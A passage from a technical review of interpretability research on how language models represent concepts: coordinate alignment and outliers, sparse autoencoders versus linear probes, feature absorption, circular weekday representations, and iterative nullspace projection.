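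For each concept, they found the coordinate with the strongest correlation on training examples and measured its correlation on new ones. They then repeated the test after rotating the activations at random and after searching for the best possible rotation. On average, the original coordinates did better than the random rotations for every type of concept, with gains in correlation from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for sensory ratings. Depending on the type of concept, 9 to 12 of the 12 models showed a gain. But the best rotation did much better than the original coordinates, even when the same rotation was used for all the concepts. Concepts therefore lie slightly closer to the coordinate axes than chance would predict, but mostly between them.

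Part of this small advantage could come from the outliers. Suppose that one of 1,000 coordinates has a standard deviation of 20 across texts, that the others have a standard deviation of 1, and that the large coordinate is unrelated to the concept. A random rotation spreads the large coordinate's variation across all the new coordinates, so their average variance is about 1.4 rather than 1. This much extra noise lowers a coordinate's correlation with the concept by about 15%, even if the concept was never on an axis. De Varda and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding the first token and certain final tokens, which had extremely large activations. Standardising the coordinates before rotating them would be a stronger control.

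De Varda and colleagues also found that the coordinates of different models partly match. When they paired each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, the average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. In small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, this gap grew from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 after it, mostly in the later part of training.

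The advantage therefore seems to be mostly learned, but the study did not compare optimisers, so it does not show that Adam causes it. De Varda and colleagues suggest that, because Adam scales the update to each of the MLP's output weights separately, a residual coordinate might end up receiving most of its input from a few neurons and respond to the same things as they do. Repeating the tests on models trained with Adam and OrthoAdam would show whether the optimiser matters.

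### What outliers do to probes

Outliers can distort a probe's results even if they have nothing to do with concepts. If two unrelated activations both have the value 100 on one coordinate and random values with a standard deviation of 1 on 999 others, their cosine similarity is about 0.91. Subtracting each coordinate's mean fixes this only if the outlier is the same in every activation.

An outlier that varies is more of a problem. Suppose an outlier coordinate has a standard deviation of 20 and is unrelated to the concept, while the concept raises an ordinary coordinate, whose standard deviation is 1, by 1. With 100 texts per class, sampling error gives the difference between the outlier's class means a standard deviation of 2.8. The outlier will have the larger absolute difference in about 70% of samples, so a 1-sparse probe that ranks coordinates by absolute difference of means will choose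 the wrong one.

Penalties on the probe's weights add to the problem, because they favour coordinates with large values. For the same effect on the probe's score, the L1 penalty on this outlier's weight is 1/20 of the penalty on an ordinary coordinate's weight, and the L2 penalty is 1/400. A probe may then look localised because it relies on a few large coordinates, whether or not the model represents the concept there.

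Standardising the activations removes these advantages. Researchers who average activations over a text should usually also leave out the first token. In the 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained with Adam, the largest activation averaged 56,798 on the first token and 7,051 on the others, so the first token could dominate the average.

### Choosing a concept's coordinate in advance

Developers can also deliberately place a concept on a coordinate. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) did this in small autoencoders, which reconstruct their input after passing it through a hidden layer. The input was a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, and the hidden layer had four or five coordinates. The networks scaled each hidden activation z to length 1.

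To place red on the first coordinate, Fraser and Wielopolski added the penalty

1 − z·v, where v = (1, 0, 0, …),

for examples with the label "red". The penalty is zero when z points exactly along v. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples had this label. Another penalty, the average of (z·z′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples, kept the activations from bunching together. The high power means that a pair with a cosine of 0.99 costs 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 costs almost nothing.

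The activations took the intended arrangement in all 60 training runs for each of the two main designs. Fraser and Wielopolski then removed red from one of the best models by subtracting the component of z along v. The reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 they would expect if the network produced grey instead. The errors for lime, purple and cyan stayed at 0.

Permanently deleting the first coordinate's weights was less selective, raising the error by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. The penalty had put red on the coordinate but had not kept other colours off it. A second design added penalties that pushed all the examples away from the coordinate early in training, before the network moved red onto it. Deleting the weights then removed red and left cyan intact, though the selectivity varied more between runs. A concept can therefore lie on a single coordinate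 that other concepts also use, in which case deleting the coordinate damages them too.

These results show that a training penalty can localise a concept with very few labels, but the task is much easier than localising a concept in a language model. Colours vary in only three dimensions, so a hidden layer with four or five dimensions can represent them without superposition. Red colours are also easy to label, whereas people may disagree about which texts are deceptive. Fraser and Wielopolski propose testing the method on transformers the size of GPT-2. They do not know whether a transformer's residual connections would let it bypass the chosen coordinate, or how many concepts developers could anchor before the penalties harmed the model's performance.

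## Does a learned sparse dictionary isolate concepts better than a probe?

Because most concepts in the residual stream don't line up with single coordinate axes, researchers have tried to learn a better set of directions. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled texts. It learns thousands of directions at once, in the hope that each will match one concept. SAEs became popular when individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret, a view disputed in the recent work on neurons.

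### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z:

z = σ(Ex + b).

Each row of the matrix E is a weight vector like a probe's, and the function σ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few numbers that remain:

x̂ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + c.

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on form the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

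‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a charge for the active numbers in z).

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the numbers in z "latents" rather than "features", because a latent may not match any feature of the model.

SAEs differ mainly in how they make z sparse. Early ones used ReLU for σ and an L1 penalty, which also shrinks the latents that stay active. If one latent is enough to rebuild an activation of strength 1, minimising (1 − z)² + λz gives z = 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ is 0.2. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents in a batch, so complicated texts can have more active latents than simple ones. JumpReLU leaves a latent unchanged if it reaches a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, and training penalises the number of active latents rather than their size.

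Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. They use the decoder vector vᵢ as the concept direction, rather than the matching row of the encoder, because the encoder also has to cancel interference. Haufe and colleagues explained this for classifiers of brain data.

A probe requires only that one concept can be read from a weighted sum of the activation's values, while an SAE requires the whole activation to be a sum of a few directions from a large set. If it is, the SAE can also learn the interfering concepts and separate them from the one we want.

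Even a perfect dictionary may not isolate concepts, because the encoder is so simple. The three concepts A, B and C lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A latent for A should be 1 whether A occurs alone, with B or with C. Its encoder weights would then have to be perpendicular to both B and C, which in a plane is possible only if the weights are zero. Sparse coding, which searches for the sparsest combination of directions, correctly finds strengths of 1, 1 and 0 for the activation A + B. It is slower because it solves a new optimisation problem for every activation.

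### Are activations sums of a few directions?

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested the sparsity assumption by applying sparse coding to the activations of small models. To estimate the average number of active directions per activation, they divided the final loss by the product of λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, and the average size of the largest coefficient. If six equally strong directions reconstruct every activation perfectly, the result is 6. On synthetic data, the estimate was close to the true number up to about 20, then levelled off.

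Deng and colleagues found that the word embeddings of BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2 models all scored far below random Gaussian vectors, as expected if each embedding is a sum of a few directions. In four small BERT models, every layer looked sparse, especially the first and last. But the researchers did not compare the models with untrained ones, so the sparsity may not come from training.

Garg and colleagues proved a bound for linear probes in which the number of dimensions a model needs grows roughly with the square of k, the number of concepts present at once, but only with the logarithm of m, the total number of concepts.

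To see why, suppose that at most four concepts are present and that a linear probe's reading may be wrong by up to 0.5. Each concept present may then contribute an error of up to 0.125. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so halving the permitted overlap requires four times as many dimensions. If μ is the permitted overlap, then

d = (4/μ²) × ln m

dimensions are enough. For a million concepts, that is about 3,500 dimensions, fewer than Llama 3.1 8B has in its residual stream. A second million concepts would require only about 180 more dimensions, but allowing eight concepts to be present at once would raise the total to about 14,000.

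Garg and colleagues also proved that no other arrangement can do much better. If there are too few dimensions, every large group of concepts includes a pair in which one concept's probe responds to the other. Counting these pairs shows that some probe must respond to at least 2k other concepts. At least k of them shift its reading in the same direction, so the probe gives a wrong reading on a text containing those k concepts.

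Adding a bias and a function such as ReLU barely changes this limit, so it also applies to an SAE's encoder, but not to sparse coding, which needs far fewer dimensions. The limit is for probes that must work on every possible combination of concepts. A probe that may fail on rare combinations can work with fewer dimensions. The theory shows that models have room for a huge number of linearly readable concepts, but it doesn't show that they represent that many.

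### SAE probes on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAEs with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and places in Manhattan. The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million entries.

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, fitted to the 16 or 128 latents from the SAE's encoder whose means differed most between classes. The other methods were fitted to the original activations, and included logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

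With many SAEs to choose from, one will beat the baselines on some task by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data for each task and tested only that one. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

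SAEs should have a better chance when labels are scarce or unreliable, because their latents might already match the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested four harder settings:

| Setting | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain as an extra option |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain as an extra option |
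| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Changed test texts | New languages, altered names and harder examples, in eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

SAE probes won on some tasks, but they lost to logistic regression on average in every setting. One likely reason is that the encoder discards information, since the SAE rebuilds the activation imperfectly. Selecting 16 latents discards more. SAE probes did better with more latents and with SAEs that kept more latents active, as we would expect if lost information were the cause. Dictionary width mattered little.

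The selected latents can also be irrelevant to the task. In a task about the phrase "living room", one of the eight latents with the largest differences of means responded to materials for scientific experiments. OpenAI's o1 model ranked the eight by relevance, and keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on translated texts by 0.024. Being able to interpret the latents helped diagnose a bad probe, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could match SAEs at detecting problems in the datasets.

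### Detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting concepts and for steering. For each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, it used 500 concepts taken from automated descriptions of SAE latents. This should favour SAEs, since every concept already has a latent that supposedly represents it.

For each concept, the supervised methods learned from 144 examples, half of which contained the concept. The detection test also included difficult negative examples, such as texts that used a related word in a different sense. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. SAEs were not competitive, and the SAE methods Wu and colleagues tested included one that used the labelled examples to select the best latent.

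For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than both the difference of means and ReFT-r1, a new method that trains a single direction for both detection and steering.

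Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels were partly to blame. They matched latents from Gemma-2-9B to the tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site, after filtering out latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output. To steer, they set the chosen latent zᵢ to a value α and added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild. The result is

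x + (α − zᵢ)vᵢ,

which means that SAE steering also adds a vector along a single direction.

On several of the sites, these latents steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method, did in Wu and colleagues' tests. Prompting still did better. The latents steered better than randomly chosen ones when both kept their original automated labels, so some of the gain came from choosing better latents.

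This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what some latents can do, but it isn't a fair comparison with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts that SAEs matched well and compared the results with LoRA's scores on a different set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which had simpler labels. Their method also needs labelled texts, so SAEs lose one of their main advantages over a probe.

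SAEs do better when compared with the model's own coordinates. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B. About 38% of the residual coordinates they identified were common to all four, compared with 18% of the latents they identified in an SAE with about 16,000 entries.

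Each unit was also scored from 0 to 1 on how well its activations separated topics. For 14 encyclopedia topics, the average score rose from 0.405 for residual coordinates to 0.680 for an SAE with about 65,000 latents. Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because a unit that is active for only one topic automatically receives a 1, and this is more likely for sparse latents. Residual coordinates are also a weaker baseline than MLP neurons or trained probes.

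### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a broad entry with several narrower ones. In Pythia-160M, *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) found an entry for plants that matched several entries in a dictionary four times as large. The matching entries responded to plant species, growing plants and flowers.

Absorption is harder to notice because a broad latent still seems to represent its concept, but it stays inactive on some examples where narrower latents activate instead. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from SAEs trained on Google's text embedding model, which turns each text into one vector. The table shows how often the latent for the prefix "a" was active on three narrower prefixes.

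| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, "ab" had its own latent, whose direction mixed "ab" and "a", so the SAE could reconstruct many "ab" examples without using the general "a" latent. A researcher who relied on the "a" latent would miss about three-quarters of these examples.

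The sparsity rule encourages such mixtures. Suppose that "pet" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the activation for every text about a dog contains both at strength 1. Reconstructing it with separate entries for "pet" and "dog" takes two active latents with a total strength of 2. A single entry of length 1 halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with one active latent of strength 1.41. Both an L1 penalty and a penalty on the number of active latents are therefore lower for the mixture.

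The size of the dictionary also affects which concepts it isolates. With only one entry, the best choice is mostly "pet" with some "dog" and "cat" mixed in. With two entries, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, the dictionary can represent each concept separately. Peng and colleagues call the mixtures "molecules" and the separate concepts "atoms". A molecule can also combine loosely related concepts. For example, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 entries responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films.

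The limit on active latents per text, not just size, contributed to the middle dictionary's poor result. Peng and colleagues set the limit at 32 in the smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest ones. When they set it at 128 in all of them, the dip for "a" disappeared.

### Do different dictionaries find the same concepts?

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data can learn substantially different dictionaries when only the random seed differs. This finding, together with feature splitting, led many researchers to regard SAE features as unstable.

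Peng and colleagues argue that much of this variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying concepts. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set, that nearly every combination of K directions occurs, and that the directions are distinct enough for an activation to determine which are present. They prove that any dictionary with fewer directions than this set must sometimes use at least 2K of them to describe an activation exactly. They also prove that a smaller, approximate dictionary should recover the most common concepts first, if it permits the right number of active latents. Larger dictionaries should keep these entries and add rarer ones.

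One test used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries for two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. In the dictionaries of 4,096 entries, 73% of the directions for Google's model and 69% for the Llama-based model had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap never exceeded 15%.

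A match required a cosine of at least 0.7, whereas two random directions in Google's model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart. In the prefix example, the absorbed "a" entry has a cosine of about 0.9 with its counterpart in the largest dictionary, so it would count as a match even though the two are active on very different examples. Matching latents by their activations instead gave somewhat lower figures, 60% and 66%. These tests also used embedding models, whereas most researchers use SAEs on residual streams, which Peng and colleagues suggest testing next.

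Choi and colleagues investigated why training runs differ. They generated synthetic 768-dimensional activations, with about 60 directions active at a time, and trained SAEs to recover the directions. The table shows the average cosine between the true and recovered directions when all the true directions were equally common.

| Number of true directions | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
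| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Even when an SAE recovered the dictionary well, its encoder was inaccurate. The latents of the ReLU SAE with 3,072 directions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true strengths. When Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with sparse coding, the correlation rose to 0.98.

The paper's own method, ConSDL, therefore uses sparse coding throughout training. It then re-estimates the strengths of the active entries without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage the penalty causes, and discourages similar directions among entries that are active together. ConSDL recovered the synthetic dictionaries almost perfectly, including those in which some directions were much more common than others.

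On real activations from two small language models and two vision models, matched dictionary entries from different runs had an average cosine of 0.84, and their strengths had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures were 18% and 36% higher than the average SAE's, though the best rival SAE's cosine was only 2% lower. In the largest dictionary for one vision model, about 9,000 of the 12,288 entries were consistent between runs, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE.

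ConSDL's dictionary was more consistent between runs, but it did not make better probes. On the same 113 tasks, a single ConSDL latent had an average AUROC of 0.73 for Pythia-160M, equal to the best SAEs, and five latents reached 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the best SAE. ConSDL's consistency between runs also did not extend to dictionaries of different sizes. In examples for golden retrievers and plants, it divided a broad entry into several as the dictionary grew, while ReLU SAEs kept nearly the same entry.

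Some of the remaining instability may be harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Groups of unstable latents often spanned the same few dimensions in every run, but the individual latents pointed in different directions.

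Similar directions may also affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends checking whether removing each of two matched latents changes the output in the same way. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Dictionaries for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent from texts that activated it. To score the description, a language model then judged whether highlighted words in other texts activated the latent.

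The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped across the layers, but the difference was clearer in the smallest model. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared. The scores then fell to about chance, so the test can give low scores when there is nothing to describe.

The latents in random networks seem to have scored well because they were simple. Many responded to only one or a few tokens, and a language model can easily describe a latent that is active on one word. In the trained models, the latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A score based only on the accuracy of descriptions can fail to reflect this difference.

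Text may already have the structure that SAEs look for, since any given word or topic is absent from most passages. If the input to a random layer is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of a few new directions. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks could preserve this structure or strengthen it, but they do not establish which explanation is correct.

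A high automated score is therefore evidence that a latent has a recognisable trigger, but not that the model learned the concept. The same problem affects Peng and colleagues' comparison of two embedding models, whose largest dictionaries had about 11,000 matching latents. Both models processed the same texts, so some matches could reflect patterns in the texts rather than concepts both models learned.

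### Concepts of the model or products of the penalty?

When one concept always comes with another, the activations may not determine a unique direction for it. If every text about dogs is also about pets, we can write the same activation in many ways:

pet + dog = 1.5 × pet + (dog − 0.5 × pet).

The second version's "dog" direction is 27 degrees from the first version's, but each version has two active latents, and these are active on the same texts in both versions. Only the third version, which has a single latent for "pet plus dog", produces absorption. All three rebuild the activation perfectly, so which one the SAE learns depends on the sparsity rule.

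More varied texts can rule out the third version. If "dog" has strength 1 and "pet" only 0.5 in some texts, a dictionary with entries for "pet plus dog" and "pet" would need to give its "pet" latent a strength of −0.5, which SAEs don't allow. Peng and colleagues' theory assumes that such texts exist. Even then, it guarantees only that large dictionaries recover which texts contain each concept, not that they find a unique direction for "dog".

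A dictionary entry that disappears when k changes from 32 to 128 is more likely to be an artefact of the sparsity rule than one that persists across settings, seeds and collections of text. A persistent entry probably reflects real structure in the activations. Attributing that structure to the model's training also requires a comparison with a dictionary trained on the same architecture with random weights.

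When researchers can already label a concept, the evidence favours an ordinary probe or a difference of means. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concepts to label. A researcher can then use a latent to find a candidate concept and train a probe on labelled examples of it, including examples on which the latent was inactive.

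## Is one direction enough for one concept?

A sparse autoencoder sometimes represents what looks like one concept with many similar entries. This may be because the concept fills a plane or follows a curve, which no single direction can describe. The days of the week are the best-studied example.

### The weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, distinguish concepts that need several dimensions from combinations of simpler concepts. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its values into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. The first is that a and b are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are. The second is that the inputs fall into two separate groups and b is zero throughout one of them, as when each breed of dog has its own direction. Otherwise,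 the feature is irreducible.

On a circle, a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to at most two values, so the two positions are not independent, however the circle is rotated. Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come to meeting them. For the second condition, they looked for the narrow band that contains the most points. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced points on a circle, such a band contains at most two of them. If each day instead had its own perpendicular direction, a band around zero on Monday's direction would contain the other six.

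Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE could rebuild any point in a plane from two dictionary entries, but both would usually have to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE instead tends to learn many similar entries that point to different parts of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the entries by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, and these groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility among 1,000. Another dimension usually corresponded to how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape resembled a cone. Engels and colleagues found few other shapes they could interpret, and they don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

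To test whether models use the circle of weekdays, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 combinations of starting day and number of days correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers took the activation at the word for the starting day, kept its five directions of greatest variance, and fitted a linear probe with two outputs, cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), where k is the number of the day. These outputs place the activation at a point on the plane of the circle. The researchers then moved that point to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they also varied the point's distance from the centre, the results suggested that the angle encodes the day.

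### What one probe reads from a circle

In this example, Monday is at an angle of 0 and each later day is a seventh of a turn further on. The table shows the readings of two probes, one with weights (1, 0) and the other turned 13 degrees from it.

| Probe | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Turned by 13° | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

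A threshold of 0.8 on the first probe separates Monday from the other six days without error, and a similar probe can pick out any other day. But the first probe gives Tuesday and Sunday the same reading. The second probe gives every day a different reading, but the order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. We need readings along two perpendicular directions to recover the angle, and with it the order of the days.

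By Cover's formula, straight boundaries can produce 44 of the 128 possible labellings of these points. Apart from "all" and "none", they are the runs of consecutive days. The weekend is such a run, so one probe can read it. "Days that begin with T" is not, because Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday, so no linear probe on this plane can read it. (A real model may store the spelling elsewhere in the activation.)

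Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* that the shape in which a model embeds a concept determines which functions of that concept a linear probe can read. If the activations also contained a circle that the days went round twice a week and another that they went round three times, the seven days would occupy six dimensions, and a linear probe could read any labelling of them.

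The weekday circle therefore contradicts the claim that each concept has one dimension, but not the claim that linear probes can read concepts. Engels and colleagues interpret their result this way, and so does Hewitt, whose steering experiments challenge the linear representation hypothesis more directly.

### Curves and surfaces in newer models

Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) argues that curved shapes are common in neural networks and that researchers need tools designed for such shapes. Its opening post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, acknowledges that some definitions of "linear" allow curves, so it uses the word only for models with one direction per concept.

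The series draws on *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026). They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Weekdays and months formed loops, while letters and ages formed open curves. They also fitted similar curves to the model's output probabilities. The table shows how strongly distances between answers along the output curve correlated with two kinds of distance between their activations.

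| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Any two curves that pass through the answers in the same order at fairly even spacing would show some of this agreement, so the steering experiment is better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, probability shifted smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. On a perfect circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies 22% of the way from the centre to the edge, so it is not very close to any day. These results suggest that adding a single vector is a poor way to move between values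 of a concept, but a linear probe can still read whether the answer is Wednesday.

A model can also have a circle in its activations without calculating by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 and converting 14 to February, although its months form a circle. The model places numbers on several circles. In an example from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the number 17 is at position 1 on a circle of 2, position 2 on a circle of 5, position 7 on a circle of 10 and position 17 on a circle of 100. A linear probe can therefore separate odd numbers from even ones using one direction on the circle of 2, even though the odd numbers are scattered around the circle of 100. The team changed the model's answers by moving the positions on all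 the circles at once, but to do so they enlarged the circles to many times their natural size, which they admit leaves the account incomplete.

Other shapes are compatible with linear readout. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a smooth curve that represents the number of characters in a line of text. Ten dictionary directions, with two or three active at a time, reconstruct 150 points on the curve well. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) finds that Mistral Large 2 represents stars and constellations on a sphere according to their positions in the sky. A single probe could distinguish one half of the sky from the other, but we would need three to recover a star's position. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a probe can read a quantity locally even when its representation is strongly curved.

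When an SAE represents such a curve in a real model, each entry tends to cover one region of it. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows one entry for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Someone reading the labels one by one could miss that these entries belong to the same scale.

*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) estimates how common multi-dimensional concepts are, using a dictionary whose entries are groups of 16 directions that become active together. Across 32,000 concepts in the vision model DINOv3, the groups used two to four dimensions on average. Language models may differ, since pictures show a three-dimensional world. A method that looks for groups may also combine several simple concepts into one, the mistake that the definition of an irreducible feature is meant to prevent.

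### Symbols stored by size

Small recurrent networks provide a stronger counterexample. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps its memory in a single hidden vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks gave a symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and encoded its position in the length of its vector, with longer vectors for earlier symbols.

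Decimal numbers work similarly. In 372, the digits 3, 7 and 2 share one number line at different scales. The middle digit is 7 between 70 and 79, between 170 and 179, and so on, so no single threshold can detect it. To find the 7, we have to read the 3 first and subtract 300. The network likewise outputs the first symbol, receives it back as input, and removes it from the hidden vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation" because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

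They tested three explanations by trying to change symbols in the network's memory. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Assumed form of storage | Size 48 | Size 64 | Size 128 | Size 256 | Size 512 | Size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
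| The same directions at different sizes | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The third kind of edit also works on the large networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone proves little. The failure of both linear explanations at the two smallest sizes is stronger evidence. Network size does not explain this failure, because the linear method works on equally small networks trained without feeding their outputs back in. At size 64, linear probes and small neural networks also failed to decode the whole sequence at once, while probes that fed each decoded symbol back in succeeded.

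This result contradicts both linear readout and the idea of one dimension per concept. How far it extends is unclear. Giving each of 30 symbols a separate direction in each of nine positions would require 270 directions, which is a lot for 64 dimensions, and the larger networks used linear storage. Onion storage also works only if the network reads the symbols back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, because transformers also store many concepts in a limited space, but did not test this.

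### Removing one direction after another

If a concept can occupy several dimensions, it may seem that we could count them by removing one direction at a time until no probe works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method of this kind, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier with weights w and replaces every activation x with

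x − w × (w·x) / (w·w),

which has no component along w. It then trains a new classifier on the result, removes that classifier's direction, and repeats until no classifier can beat guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe vectors for 7,500 words with masculine associations, 7,500 with feminine associations and 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a classifier separated the masculine words from the feminine ones perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. They used 300 rounds for BERT activations. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions" make up the gender subspace.

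But they had labelled the word vectors using a single direction, ranking the words by their component along "he" minus "she". Other directions correlated with that one, and the classifiers could use them one after another. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed the difference of means instead. This single removal protected the word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

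INLP needs more rounds because a classifier's weights also cancel noise, so projecting out their direction removes only part of the difference of means, δ. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, a second classifier still beat guessing after INLP removed the first one's direction. Removing the second direction as well erases the whole activation. With d coordinates, INLP can likewise take d rounds, even if the concept shifts only one coordinate.

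Now suppose a concept shifts all 4,096 coordinates equally, and the noise in each is independent and equally large. The best classifier points exactly along δ, so one round of INLP removes the concept completely. INLP may thus need thousands of rounds for a perfectly localised concept and only one for a fully distributed concept. The number of probes that still succeed after repeated removal therefore does not measure how distributed a concept is. Deleting neurons one at a time is a different test, because it leaves the concept's effect on the remaining neurons unchanged.

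### Erasing a concept with one edit

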